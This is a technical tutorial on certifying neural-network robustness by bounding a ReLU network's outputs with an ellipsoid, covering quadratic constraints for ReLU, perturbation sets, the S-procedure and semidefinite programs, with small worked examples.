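# Bounding a neural network's outputs with an ellipsoid to certify robustness, by semidefinite and sum-of-squares programming

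## The problem: classifiers, output sets and enclosing ellipsoids

A neural-network classifier turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of scores, one for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Changes to the input too slight for a person to notice can change the prediction. Robustness certification means proving, for one network and one input, that no change up to a stated size changes the prediction. One way to prove this is to compute an ellipsoid (an ellipse in any number of dimensions) that contains every list of scores the network could produce from the altered inputs, then check that the same class has the highest score at every point in the ellipsoid.

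### Networks, scores and margins

A feedforward network passes a vector through a series of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies a fixed function to every entry. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With one hidden layer the network f is

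z = ReLU(Ux + u),  y = f(x) = Cz + c,

where x is the input, z lists the values of the hidden neurons and y is the output. Deeper networks repeat the first step. A neuron is active at x if the number entering its ReLU is positive, and inactive otherwise.

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a network with three hidden neurons that computes the larger of two numbers, as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The last two terms add up to x₂, and the first adds the difference when x₁ is larger. Bollig then keeps the layout but changes the weights to values such as 0.33 and 1.13. The new network returns 3.049 for the input (3, 2) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It seems to approximate the maximum, but we can't tell from reading the weights how close the approximation is, or whether it holds for other inputs. Trained networks are just as hard to read, and far larger.

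For a classifier with K classes, y has K entries. Let i\* be the class that the network predicts at the original input x\*. The margin over another class i is the predicted class's score minus the other's, f_i\*(x) − f_i(x). The inputs under consideration form the perturbation set X, usually a ball of radius ε around x\*. In an L∞ ball each entry of the input may move by at most ε. In an L2 ball the ordinary Euclidean distance from x\* is at most ε. The network is ε-robust at x\* for the chosen norm if it predicts i\* for every x in X, which is certain when every margin stays positive on X. (Robustness is not correctness, and a network can be robustly wrong.)

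For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, robustness in L∞ is a much stronger requirement than robustness in L2 at the same ε. The image has 784 entries, so the corners of its L∞ ball of radius ε lie at Euclidean distance 28ε from the centre.

### The output set and why it is hard to compute

Robustness depends on the output set f(X), the set of all outputs f(x) for x in X. This set is typically not convex. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and two outputs, y₁ = x and y₂ = ReLU(x). (This is a ReLU network, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).) Its output set is a bent line running from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and on to (1, 1). A convex set contains the whole segment between any two of its points, but the midpoint of this line's two ends, (0, ½), is not on the line.

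Larger networks have many more bends. For a fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). So X splits into convex regions, one for each pattern that occurs on X, and f(X) is the union of their images under these affine functions. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU* (2017) computes the output set region by region, as a union of polyhedra, but the number of regions can be very large. For a network with d inputs and ℓ layers, of which ℓ − 1 are hidden with at most n neurons each, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound of order n^((ℓ−1)d). One hidden layer of 100 neurons divides a two-dimensional input space into at most 5,051 regions, while with 784 inputs all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns can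 occur.

No exact method is probably fast on every network. Verification asks whether all outputs from a given input set lie in a given target set. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that this is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Froese and colleagues show that checking the regions one by one is essentially the best possible, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve logical satisfiability problems. The problem is also hard for thin networks. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), by Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, proves that deciding whether some input meets an output condition is NP-complete for networks with a single input in [0, 1] and only four neurons per layer, but many layers. With one neuron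 per layer, the problem is easy. These are worst-case results, and exact solvers do settle the question for many small networks.

A verifier can instead compute a simpler set that contains f(X). If the predicted class has the highest score at every point of this larger set, it has the highest score at every true output, and the network is robust. If some point of the larger set favours another class, the test is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that point. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, accept such false alarms in exchange for a tractable method. How often they occur depends on how closely the larger set fits f(X). Attack algorithms search X for an input that changes the class. They can disprove robustness by finding one, but they cannot prove robustness, because the search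 may miss such an input. For some inputs, neither approach determines whether the network is robust.

### Ellipsoids

An ellipsoid is what an invertible affine map makes of the unit ball. Every ellipsoid in the output space has the form

{y : ‖Qy + b‖ ≤ 1},

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, b is a vector and Q is a positive definite matrix, meaning a symmetric matrix with vᵀQv > 0 for every nonzero vector v. To read off the shape, set w = Qy + b and solve for y, which gives y = −Q⁻¹b + Q⁻¹w with w ranging over the unit ball. The centre is therefore −Q⁻¹b. The semi-axes are the reciprocals of Q's eigenvalues, and the volume is the volume of the unit ball divided by det Q. A larger determinant means a smaller ellipsoid.

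Statisticians and control engineers often write the same set as {y : (y − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − μ) ≤ 1}, with centre μ and shape matrix Σ. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) converts to this form with μ = −Q⁻¹b and Σ = Q⁻². In the other direction, Q = Σ^(−1/2) and b = −Qμ. This is called the centre-and-covariance form because Σ would be the covariance matrix, up to scale, of a Gaussian random vector. A robustness proof involves no probabilities, so there Σ only describes a shape. Q and b are easier to optimize over because, for each fixed y, the condition ‖Qy + b‖ ≤ 1 is convex in Q and b together, and so is the quantity to minimize, −log det Q. In terms of Σ, that quantity is ½ log det Σ, which is concave.

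Every bounded set that is not flat (contained in a hyperplane) has exactly one enclosing ellipsoid of least volume, called the Löwner ellipsoid. *The extremal volume ellipsoids of convex bodies, their symmetry properties* (Güler and Gürtuna, 2007) proves existence by compactness. Ellipsoids that are too long or too far away have too much volume to be minimal, and a minimum exists among the rest. For uniqueness, suppose the ellipsoids ‖Q₁y + b₁‖ ≤ 1 and ‖Q₂y + b₂‖ ≤ 1 both attain the least volume. By the triangle inequality, the average (Q, b) of (Q₁, b₁) and (Q₂, b₂) also defines an ellipsoid containing the set. If Q₁ and Q₂ differ, the strict concavity of log det makes det Q larger than the common value of det Q₁ and det Q₂, so the average ellipsoid has less volume, a contradiction. If only b₁ and b₂ differ, every point y of the set satisfies ‖Qy + b‖² ≤ 1 − ‖b₁ − b₂‖²/4, so a smaller ellipsoid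 also contains the set. Löwner knew the result but did not publish it. According to *Löwner–John Ellipsoids* (Henk, 2012), the first general proof in print seems to date from 1957.

An invertible affine map y ↦ Ty + t multiplies every volume by |det T|, so it maps the Löwner ellipsoid of a set, the smallest-volume ellipsoid containing it, to the Löwner ellipsoid of the set's image. If the original ellipsoid has centre μ and shape matrix Σ, the new one has centre Tμ + t and shape matrix TΣTᵀ. Rescaling the scores therefore does not change which ellipsoid is best.

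An ellipsoid is convex, so it contains the toy network's bent line exactly when it contains the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Every triangle is an affine image of an equilateral one, whose Löwner ellipse is the circle through its corners. Applying the same affine map to the circle gives the triangle's Löwner ellipse, which has centre (0, ⅓) and shape matrix Σ with rows (4/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 4/9). In the other form, Q has rows (1.350, −1.085) and (−1.085, 2.797), and b is (0.362, −0.932). The ellipse's area is π/det Q, about 1.21, compared with 0.5 for the triangle and zero for the line.

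If we add 0.2 to the second score, class 2 beats class 1 by at least 0.2 for every x between −1 and 1, so a prediction of class 2 is robust. The ellipse also moves up by 0.2, but y₂ − y₁ falls as low as −0.13 on it, so even the best ellipse fails to prove this robustness. If we add 0.5 instead, the lowest value on the ellipse is 0.17 and the proof succeeds.

Henk recounts a theorem of Fritz John that limits how loosely the Löwner ellipsoid can fit a convex body. In K dimensions, the ellipsoid fits inside the body once it is shrunk towards its centre by a factor of K. If the body has a centre of symmetry, √K is enough. With ten classes, the Löwner ellipsoid therefore overshoots the convex hull of the output set by a factor of at most ten, measured from the ellipsoid's centre. This bound does not extend to the ellipsoids that the method computes. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Geometric problems*,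 point out that finding the Löwner ellipsoid is a convex problem whose constraint can still be hard to evaluate. For f(X), checking the constraint is itself a verification problem, so the method replaces it with a stricter condition that a computer can check. The resulting outer ellipsoid is proved to contain f(X) but is usually larger than the smallest one.

Boxes and polytopes are the obvious alternatives to ellipsoids. A box bounds each score separately and takes 2K numbers to describe, while an ellipsoid takes K(K + 3)/2. For ten classes, that is 20 against 65. The extra numbers describe correlation between scores. In the toy network before any addition, the true minimum of y₂ − y₁ is 0. The smallest box, with y₁ between −1 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 1, gives a lower bound of −1, and the ellipse gives −⅓. A polytope with a face in the right direction gives exactly 0, but someone has to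 choose the directions beforehand, and each face needs its own bound.

No single type of container gives the tightest fit for every shape. The smallest ellipsoid around a cube in K dimensions is the ball through its corners. For K = 10, that ball has about 249 times the cube's volume, while the smallest cube around a ball has about 400 times the ball's volume. Althoff (2021), in *Guaranteed State Estimation in CORA 2021*, says the main disadvantage of ellipsoids is that intersecting two of them, or taking their Minkowski sum (the set of all sums of a point from each), generally doesn't produce an ellipsoid. A calculation with many such steps therefore has to repeatedly replace its results with larger ellipsoids that enclose them.

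### Semidefinite programs

A computer can check whether a symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, which means that vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v, or equivalently that M has no negative eigenvalues. The two-by-two matrix with rows (p, q) and (q, r) is positive semidefinite exactly when p ≥ 0, r ≥ 0 and pr ≥ q².

A semidefinite program (SDP) minimizes a linear function of some variables while requiring a matrix that depends affinely on them to be positive semidefinite. For example, an SDP can find the smallest number γ that 2x − x² never exceeds. The difference γ − 2x + x² equals vᵀMv, where v = (1, x) and M has rows (γ, −1) and (−1, 1). If M is positive semidefinite, written M ⪰ 0, the difference is never negative and γ is a valid bound. The SDP therefore minimizes γ subject to M ⪰ 0. This constraint holds exactly when the determinant of M, γ − 1, is nonnegative, so the smallest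 γ is 1. The bound can be checked by hand, because 1 − 2x + x² = (1 − x)², which is never negative.

The ellipsoid method does the same on a larger scale. ReLU can be described exactly by quadratic equations and inequalities, so the claim that an ellipsoid contains f(X) becomes a claim about quadratic expressions, which a positive semidefinite matrix can prove. The volume complicates this because −log det Q is not linear. *Determinant maximization with linear matrix inequality constraints* (Boyd, Vandenberghe and Wu, 1996) treats problems with such a term as a separate class, which includes SDPs as a special case and is still convex and tractable. The verification literature mostly calls both kinds of problem SDPs.

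### Where the method came from

Control engineers have bounded the states of linear systems with ellipsoids since the 1960s, as Althoff notes. Robust control added the practice of describing a nonlinear component by the quadratic inequalities it satisfies, and the S-procedure, which derives one quadratic inequality from several others. Fazlyab and colleagues applied these tools to feedforward networks in 2019, and in their companion paper on probabilistic verification they wrote the least-volume covering ellipsoid as a convex program. In *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021) reformulated the problem using sum-of-squares polynomials, which are sums of squared polynomials and therefore never negative. Their version applies to networks whose hidden layer is the solution of an equation. It produces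 a sequence of increasingly large programs that give smaller and smaller ellipsoids, but they tested only the first program. More recently, *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) computes least-volume ellipsoids for the next state of a system controlled by a neural network, and *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses new quadratic constraints in the same kind of program.

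## Writing the network and the input set as quadratic constraints

A short list of quadratic equations and inequalities describes a ReLU network exactly, so there is no need to list the regions on which the network is affine. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) built a semidefinite program on this description in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. They were the first to do so, according to *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022).

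### ReLU as three constraints

Let a be the number that enters a neuron and z the number that leaves it. Then z = ReLU(a) exactly when

z(z − a) = 0,  z ≥ a,  z ≥ 0.

The equation holds only if z = 0 or z = a. If a is positive, z ≥ a rules out 0, so z = a. If a is negative, z ≥ 0 rules out a, so z = 0. If a is zero, both values are 0. Conversely, z = max(a, 0) satisfies all three constraints for every a.

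All three constraints are needed. Without z ≥ a, the neuron could output 0 for a positive input, and without z ≥ 0 it could output a negative number. Without the equation, z could be any number at least as large as both a and 0.

The description is exact, but it isn't convex, because the pairs (a, z) that satisfy it form a bent line like the toy network's output set. Verification is therefore as hard as before, and the equation is now the only source of nonconvexity.

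Some formulations, including the one in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, replace the equation with z(a − z) ≥ 0. This describes the same set, because the other two constraints already force z(z − a) ≥ 0. The equation is still worth keeping because its weight in a certificate can have either sign, while an inequality's weight must be nonnegative.

In matrix form, a quadratic inequality is vᵀPv ≥ 0, where P is a symmetric matrix and v lists the input, the hidden values and the constant 1. Including the 1 lets linear inequalities such as z ≥ 0 take the same form. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that robust control usually leaves it out. In *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that every quadratic constraint without the 1 that holds for ReLU also holds for the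 flipped function −ReLU(−a), which keeps negative numbers and replaces positive ones with zero. This is because a quadratic form without the 1 has the same value at (a, z) and (−a, −z). They also proved that ReLU and the flipped function are the only functions that satisfy all of these constraints. Including the 1 allows the constraint z ≥ 0, which rules out the flipped function.

### Perturbation sets

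An L2 ball takes one inequality,

ε² − ‖x − x\*‖² ≥ 0,

and an L∞ ball takes one for each coordinate j,

ε² − (x_j − x\*_j)² ≥ 0.

A 28 by 28 image gives 784 inequalities. Each is the product of two linear ones, since ε² − t² = (ε − t)(ε + t). A similar product encodes any interval, because l_j ≤ x_j ≤ u_j holds exactly when (x_j − l_j)(u_j − x_j) ≥ 0. This is useful when x\* has pixels close to black or white, because the box can then stop at the limits of the brightness scale.

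A polytope is the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities h_i − H_i x ≥ 0. Fazlyab and colleagues encode it by multiplying these inequalities in pairs: (h_i − H_i x)(h_j − H_j x) ≥ 0 for i ≠ j. If the polytope is bounded and not empty, the products describe it exactly. Points where every factor is negative would also satisfy them, but no such points exist. The number of products grows with the square of the number of inequalities. An L∞ ball in 784 dimensions has 1,568 faces, which form 1,228,528 pairs. The coordinate-wise encoding uses only the 784 pairs of opposite faces.

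A zonotope is the image of a cube [0, 1]^m under an affine map, x = x_c + Aλ. The simplest way to handle it is to make λ the input, constrain each coordinate by λ_j(1 − λ_j) ≥ 0, and absorb the affine map into the network's first layer. An ellipsoid {x : ‖Ax + b‖ ≤ 1} needs only the constraint 1 − ‖Ax + b‖² ≥ 0.

### One equation for shallow, implicit and deep networks

For a network with one hidden layer, z = ReLU(Ux + u), the number entering neuron i is a_i = U_i x + u_i, where U_i is row i of U. Substituting this into the three ReLU constraints gives

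z_i(z_i − U_i x − u_i) = 0,  z_i ≥ U_i x + u_i,  z_i ≥ 0.

These constraints are at most quadratic in x and z together. Combined with the constraints on x, they hold exactly when x lies in X and z contains the hidden values that the network computes from x. The outputs y = Cz + c are affine in z, so they need no further constraints.

The description doesn't change much if the hidden values also feed back into themselves:

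z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + u),  y = Cz + c.

Each a_i now includes the term W_i z, and the constraints remain quadratic. But z is now defined by an equation that may have no solution or more than one. With a single neuron, for example, z = ReLU(2z + 1) has no solution, and z = ReLU(2z − 1) has two, 0 and 1.

A monotone equilibrium network, or monDEQ, avoids this by restricting W. There must be an m > 0 such that vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖² for every vector v. For one neuron, this means W ≤ 1 − m, which excludes W = 2. Chen and colleagues test a monDEQ with 87 hidden neurons that classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its quadratic description has 871 variables and 261 constraints on the neurons, plus one constraint if the input set is an L2 ball or 784 if it is an L∞ ball.

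Uniqueness follows from the slope of ReLU, which is never below 0 or above 1. If a neuron's input changes by Δa and its output by Δz, then Δz lies between 0 and Δa, so

Δz(Δa − Δz) ≥ 0.

Take two inputs that differ by Δx, and suppose that z and z′ solve the network's equation for them. Write Δz for the vector z − z′ and add up the inequality over all neurons. Since Δa = WΔz + UΔx, the sum rearranges to

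Δzᵀ(I − W)Δz ≤ ΔzᵀUΔx.

The left side is at least m‖Δz‖², and the right side is at most ‖Δz‖‖U‖‖Δx‖, where ‖U‖ is the largest factor by which U can stretch a vector. Therefore

‖Δz‖ ≤ ‖U‖‖Δx‖/m.

If the two inputs are the same, Δz must be zero, so each input has at most one solution. Proving that a solution exists takes a separate argument. If the inputs are different, the inequality limits how much the hidden values can differ.

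Feedforward networks of any depth also have this form. Consider three hidden layers,

z¹ = ReLU(U₁x + u₁),  z² = ReLU(W₂z¹ + u₂),  z³ = ReLU(W₃z² + u₃),

and stack their values into one vector z = (z¹, z², z³). Then z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + u), where u stacks the three biases and

- W has block rows (0, 0, 0), (W₂, 0, 0) and (0, W₃, 0),
- U has blocks U₁, 0 and 0.

W is strictly block lower triangular, meaning that all its nonzero blocks lie below the diagonal. The first block row gives z¹ from x, the second gives z² from z¹, and the third gives z³ from z². This is the usual forward pass, and it finds the only solution for any weights. More layers add more blocks just below the diagonal, and a connection that skips a layer adds one further down. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) stacks the layers in this order. *Implicit Deep Learning* (El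 Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues, 2019) stacks them from last to first, so its matrix is upper triangular.

A feedforward network written this way may fail the monDEQ condition. For example, with two layers of one neuron each and a weight w between them, vᵀ(I − W)v = v₁² − wv₁v₂ + v₂², which is positive for every nonzero v only if |w| < 2. Rescaling the neurons fixes this. Since ReLU(sa) = s·ReLU(a) for any s > 0, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by s and dividing its outgoing weights by s leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If layer k uses the factor s^k, every block of W is multiplied by s, and a small enough s makes W satisfy the condition. Every feedforward ReLU network can therefore be rescaled into a monDEQ, so the same description covers both, although a deep network can also be handled one layer at a time.

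### Bounds on the neurons

The constraints so far already rule out every combination of inputs and hidden values that the network cannot produce. Adding redundant constraints still helps, because a certificate combines constraints by weighting and adding them, and some true facts about the network cannot be written as weighted sums of the existing constraints.

If a hidden value z_i lies between l_i and u_i for every x in X, it satisfies the interval constraint

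(z_i − l_i)(u_i − z_i) ≥ 0.

Here u_i is an upper bound, not a bias. We can write the same constraint for a_i, the neuron's input.

Interval propagation finds such bounds with little computation. In the first layer, a_i is an affine function of x, so its range has a closed formula. Over an L∞ ball, a_i differs from its value at x\* by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights in U_i. Over an L2 ball, the difference is at most ε times the Euclidean length of U_i. In each case a_i reaches both limits, so these bounds cannot be improved. With 784 weights of equal size, the L∞ range is 28 times as wide as the L2 range for the same ε.

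Applying ReLU to the ends of the range for a_i gives the range for z_i. The lower bound on the input to a neuron in the next layer is the bias plus a weighted sum of the z_i, with each z_i set to its lower bound if its weight is positive and its upper bound if its weight is negative. Swapping the two bounds gives the upper bound on the input. Repeating this layer by layer takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The method treats the neurons in a layer as though they could vary independently, so the ranges are valid but usually become too wide as depth increases.

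A network with feedback has no first layer to start from. El Ghaoui and colleagues prove a bound for the case in which |W|, the matrix of absolute values of W, has no eigenvalue of size 1 or more. If each input coordinate changes by at most the corresponding entry of a vector σ, then each hidden value changes by at most the corresponding entry of

(I − |W|)⁻¹|U|σ.

*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) notes that feedforward networks always meet the condition, because the eigenvalues of a strictly triangular matrix are all zero. A monDEQ can fail it. For example, a single neuron with W = −5 satisfies the monotonicity condition with m = 6, but |W| is 5. For such networks, the inequality ‖Δz‖ ≤ ‖U‖‖Δx‖/m still bounds the hidden values. Over an L2 ball of radius ε, no hidden value moves by more than ε‖U‖/m. Over an L∞ ball of radius ε in 784 dimensions,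 the limit is 28ε‖U‖/m, because the corners lie at distance 28ε from the center.

### Stable neurons

Bounds on a_i can also show that a neuron is stable, meaning it is always active or always inactive on all of X. If the lower bound is at least 0, the neuron is always active and z_i = a_i. If the upper bound is at most 0, the neuron is always inactive and z_i = 0. In both cases, one linear equation replaces the three ReLU constraints.

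*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* removes stable neurons from a feedforward network by deleting the inactive ones and substituting a_i for z_i in the active ones, which makes the semidefinite program smaller. Fazlyab and colleagues keep the stable neurons but allow multipliers of either sign for inequalities that hold with equality. For example, the multiplier of z_i ≥ a_i may be negative when the neuron is active. Substitution is at least as strong, because it also uses every product of the equation z_i − a_i = 0 with another variable.

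The number of stable neurons depends on how the network was trained. Raghunathan and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons each, trained for robustness by different methods. On a typical input, about 20% of the neurons could switch between active and inactive in one network, and 75% in the other.

### Slope restrictions between pairs of neurons

The inequality Δz(Δa − Δz) ≥ 0 compares one neuron at two inputs. It works equally well for two neurons at the same input, because both apply the same function. For neurons i and j,

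(z_i − z_j)((a_i − a_j) − (z_i − z_j)) ≥ 0.

This is a slope restriction. It can link any two neurons, even in different layers. Chen and colleagues' 87 neurons form 3,741 pairs.

Brown and colleagues expand the product to see what it contains. Let n_i = z_i − a_i, which equals ReLU(−a_i), the size of a_i when it is negative. The ReLU constraints then read z_i ≥ 0, n_i ≥ 0 and z_i n_i = 0. Substituting a_i = z_i − n_i into the slope restriction and removing the terms z_i n_i and z_j n_j, which are zero, leaves

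z_i n_j + z_j n_i ≥ 0.

The slope restriction is the sum of two simpler constraints, z_i n_j ≥ 0 and z_j n_i ≥ 0, which both hold because all four factors are nonnegative. A program that includes them separately can give them different multipliers, but it has twice as many constraints.

Products such as z_i z_j ≥ 0 and n_i n_j ≥ 0 are valid for the same reason. Vahedi Noori and colleagues characterized every quadratic constraint, without the constant 1, that a set of n ReLU neurons satisfies for all values of a. A matrix P gives a valid constraint exactly when 2ⁿ matrices derived from P, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons, are all copositive. A matrix M is copositive if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v with no negative entries. Copositivity is hard to check, so practical programs use only part of the complete set of constraints.

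### The running example

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is small enough to follow by hand. Let x lie in [−1, 1], and let

h₁ = ReLU(x),  h₂ = ReLU(x + 1),
y₁ = h₁,  y₂ = h₁ − h₂ + 1.

The second neuron's input, x + 1, lies between 0 and 2, so the neuron is always active and h₂ = x + 1. Substituting gives y₂ = ReLU(x) − x = ReLU(−x). The first output is the positive part of x, the second is the size of its negative part, and x = y₁ − y₂.

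As x rises from −1 to 0, the output moves down the vertical axis from (0, 1) to (0, 0). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output moves along the horizontal axis to (1, 0). The output set is therefore an L made of two segments of length 1. This L is an affine image of the toy network's bent line, because the bent line's coordinates x and ReLU(x) equal y₁ − y₂ and y₁.

Because x, h₁ and h₂ are all affine functions of the outputs, every constraint can be written in terms of y₁ and y₂ alone.

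| Constraint | In x and the hidden values | In the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | 1 − x² ≥ 0 | 1 − (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ 0 |
| ReLU, h₁ not negative | h₁ ≥ 0 | y₁ ≥ 0 |
| ReLU, h₁ at least x | h₁ ≥ x | y₂ ≥ 0 |
| ReLU, equation | h₁(h₁ − x) = 0 | y₁y₂ = 0 |
| Interval constraint on h₁ | h₁(1 − h₁) ≥ 0 | y₁(1 − y₁) ≥ 0 |
| Slope restriction, h₁ and h₂ | (h₂ − h₁)(1 − (h₂ − h₁)) ≥ 0 | y₂(1 − y₂) ≥ 0 |

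The first four rows are the basic constraints, which describe the L exactly. The equation y₁y₂ = 0 puts the point on one of the axes, y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0 keep it on the nonnegative half of that axis, and the perturbation set limits its distance from the corner to 1.

The interval constraint comes from h₁ = y₁ and the range of h₁, [0, 1]. For the slope restriction, the two neurons' inputs are x and x + 1, which differ by 1, and h₂ − h₁ = 1 − y₂. The product is therefore (1 − y₂)(1 − (1 − y₂)) = y₂(1 − y₂). On the L, both constraints follow from the basic four.

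An interval constraint on h₂ would be redundant. Since h₂ ranges over [0, 2], the constraint would be h₂(2 − h₂) ≥ 0. But h₂(2 − h₂) = (x + 1)(1 − x) = 1 − x², so this is the same as the constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0 that defines the perturbation set.

The example also shows how interval propagation loses precision. From h₁ in [0, 1] and h₂ in [0, 2], it gives a range of [−1, 2] for y₂ = h₁ − h₂ + 1, but the true range is [0, 1]. Reaching −1 would require h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2 at once, yet h₂ = 2 only when x = 1, where h₁ = 1. If y₂ were the input to another ReLU neuron, the interval bounds would not show that the neuron is stable, even though y₂ is never negative.

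## Computing the ellipsoid with a semidefinite program

The smallest ellipsoid around the output set is the solution of

maximize det Q  subject to  ‖Qf(x) + b‖ ≤ 1 for every x in X,

where Q ranges over the positive definite matrices and b over the vectors. Each single constraint is convex in Q and b, but there are infinitely many of them, one for each input in X. We could keep only the constraints for a thousand sampled inputs, which leaves an easy problem, but then the ellipsoid only has to contain a thousand outputs. (Its volume is still worth knowing, because no ellipsoid around the whole output set can have less.) To rule out a violation between the samples, we would have to maximize ‖Qf(x) + b‖ over all of X, which is itself a hard verification problem.

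The way around this is to search for Q, b and a proof of containment at the same time, allowing only one simple kind of proof.

### The S-procedure

The S-procedure proves a quadratic inequality by writing it as a sum of known constraints, each times a constant multiplier, plus something that is never negative. Take a single neuron z = ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1. To prove that z ≤ 1, write

1 − z = ½(1 − z)² + ½(x − z)² + ½(1 − x²) − z(z − x).

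Expanding the right side shows that this identity holds for all real x and z. The two squares are never negative, 1 − x² is nonnegative because of the range of x, and z(z − x) is zero because z = ReLU(x). So 1 − z ≥ 0. The multipliers are ½ for the inequality 1 − x² ≥ 0 and −1 for the equation z(z − x) = 0.

Some true statements have no proof of this form. If x ranges over [−5, 1] instead, z still never exceeds 1, but the best upper bound that constant multipliers can prove from the basic constraints is 9/8:

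9/8 − z = ⅛(2 + x − 2z)² + ⅛(1 − x)(x + 5) − ½z(z − x).

The pairs (x, z) = (2.23, 2.12) and (−1.73, 0.13), rounded to two decimals, show that no other multipliers do better. The neuron cannot produce either pair, but averaged over the two, (1 − x)(x + 5) and z(z − x) are zero, and z and z − x are positive. Averaging both sides of a certificate for some bound β over the two pairs therefore gives a nonnegative right side, so β is at least the average of z, which is 9/8.

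Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for cases where the S-procedure gives an exact bound. They start from a second SDP that replaces each product of two variables with an entry of a positive semidefinite matrix. The search for multipliers is the dual of that SDP, so the two give the same bound under mild conditions, and that bound is exact when the optimal matrix has rank one. They prove exactness for networks with one hidden layer, when flat faces rather than an ellipsoid bound the outputs, but only under restrictive conditions. For a single neuron without a bias, one of their main lemmas assumes that the midpoint of the input interval is not negative, which is true of [−1, 1] but not of [−5, 1]. For box-shaped input sets, they assume a diagonal weight matrix, so that each neuron reads only one input. Trained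 networks don't have this structure, and the S-procedure's bound is normally somewhat loose.

### The certificate for an ellipsoid

The same idea works for the statement that the output lies in an ellipsoid. Let a_i = W_i z + U_i x + u_i be the number entering neuron i, with W = 0 if the network has a single hidden layer and no feedback. Let g_j(x) ≥ 0 be the constraints that define X: one for an L2 ball, or one per coordinate for an L∞ ball. We look for Q, b and multipliers such that

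1 − ‖Q(Cz + c) + b‖² = r(x, z) + Σ s_j g_j(x) + Σ τ_i z_i(z_i − a_i) + Σ ν_i(z_i − a_i) + Σ η_i z_i

for all real vectors x and z, where

- r is a quadratic polynomial that is never negative,
- the multipliers s_j, ν_i and η_i are nonnegative,
- the multipliers τ_i can have either sign.

To prove soundness, take any x in X and let z be the hidden values that the network computes from it. Then g_j(x) ≥ 0, z_i ≥ a_i and z_i ≥ 0, so the sums with s_j, ν_i and η_i are nonnegative. The sum with τ_i is zero, and r is nonnegative everywhere. The left side is therefore nonnegative, so y = Cz + c satisfies ‖Qy + b‖ ≤ 1. Since x was arbitrary, the ellipsoid contains f(X).

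By this argument, any Q, b and multipliers that satisfy the identity give a valid outer ellipsoid, even if det Q is not as large as possible. Maximizing det Q only makes the ellipsoid smaller. A solver's output satisfies the identity only up to rounding error, so the ellipsoid's validity needs a separate check.

### Collecting the coefficients

Let v = (x, z, 1). Every quadratic polynomial in x and z equals vᵀMv for exactly one symmetric matrix M, so the identity between polynomials is an identity between matrices. Three matrices are enough:

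- R is the matrix of the remainder r.
- N is the matrix of all the constraints, weighted by their multipliers and added up.
- F is the matrix for which Fᵀv = Qy + b. Its blocks are 0 in the rows for x, CᵀQ in the rows for z, and (Qc + b)ᵀ in the last row.

Let e be the vector whose last entry is 1 and whose other entries are 0, so that vᵀeeᵀv = 1. The identity then reads

R = eeᵀ − FFᵀ − N.

The remainder r is nonnegative for all x and z exactly when R ⪰ 0. If R ⪰ 0, then r(x, z) = vᵀRv is nonnegative by definition. Conversely, suppose r is nonnegative everywhere, and replace the last entry of v with any number t ≠ 0. Then vᵀRv equals t² · r(x/t, z/t), which is nonnegative. The case t = 0 follows by continuity, so R ⪰ 0.

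Let T and S be the diagonal matrices with entries τ_i and s_j, respectively, and let ν and η be the vectors of the other multipliers. For an L∞ ball with centre x\* and radius ε, the blocks of N on and above the diagonal are as follows.

| Rows, columns | Block of N |
|---|---|
| x, x | −S |
| x, z | −½UᵀT |
| z, z | T − ½(TW + WᵀT) |
| x, 1 | Sx\* − ½Uᵀν |
| z, 1 | ½(ν − Wᵀν + η − Tu) |
| 1, 1 | ε² Σ s_j − x\*ᵀSx\* − uᵀν |

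An L2 ball has a single multiplier s, so S = sI, and the first term of the last entry becomes ε²s. The factors of ½ appear because each product of two different variables occurs twice in vᵀNv, once above the diagonal and once below.

The diagonal entry of R for z_i is −τ_i(1 − W_ii) minus the squared length of column i of QC, and it must be nonnegative. Since 1 − W_ii is positive for monDEQs and feedforward networks, τ_i can't be positive. With only the basic constraints, allowing τ_i to take either sign therefore doesn't help. It can help once other constraints with a −z_i² term are added, such as interval constraints.

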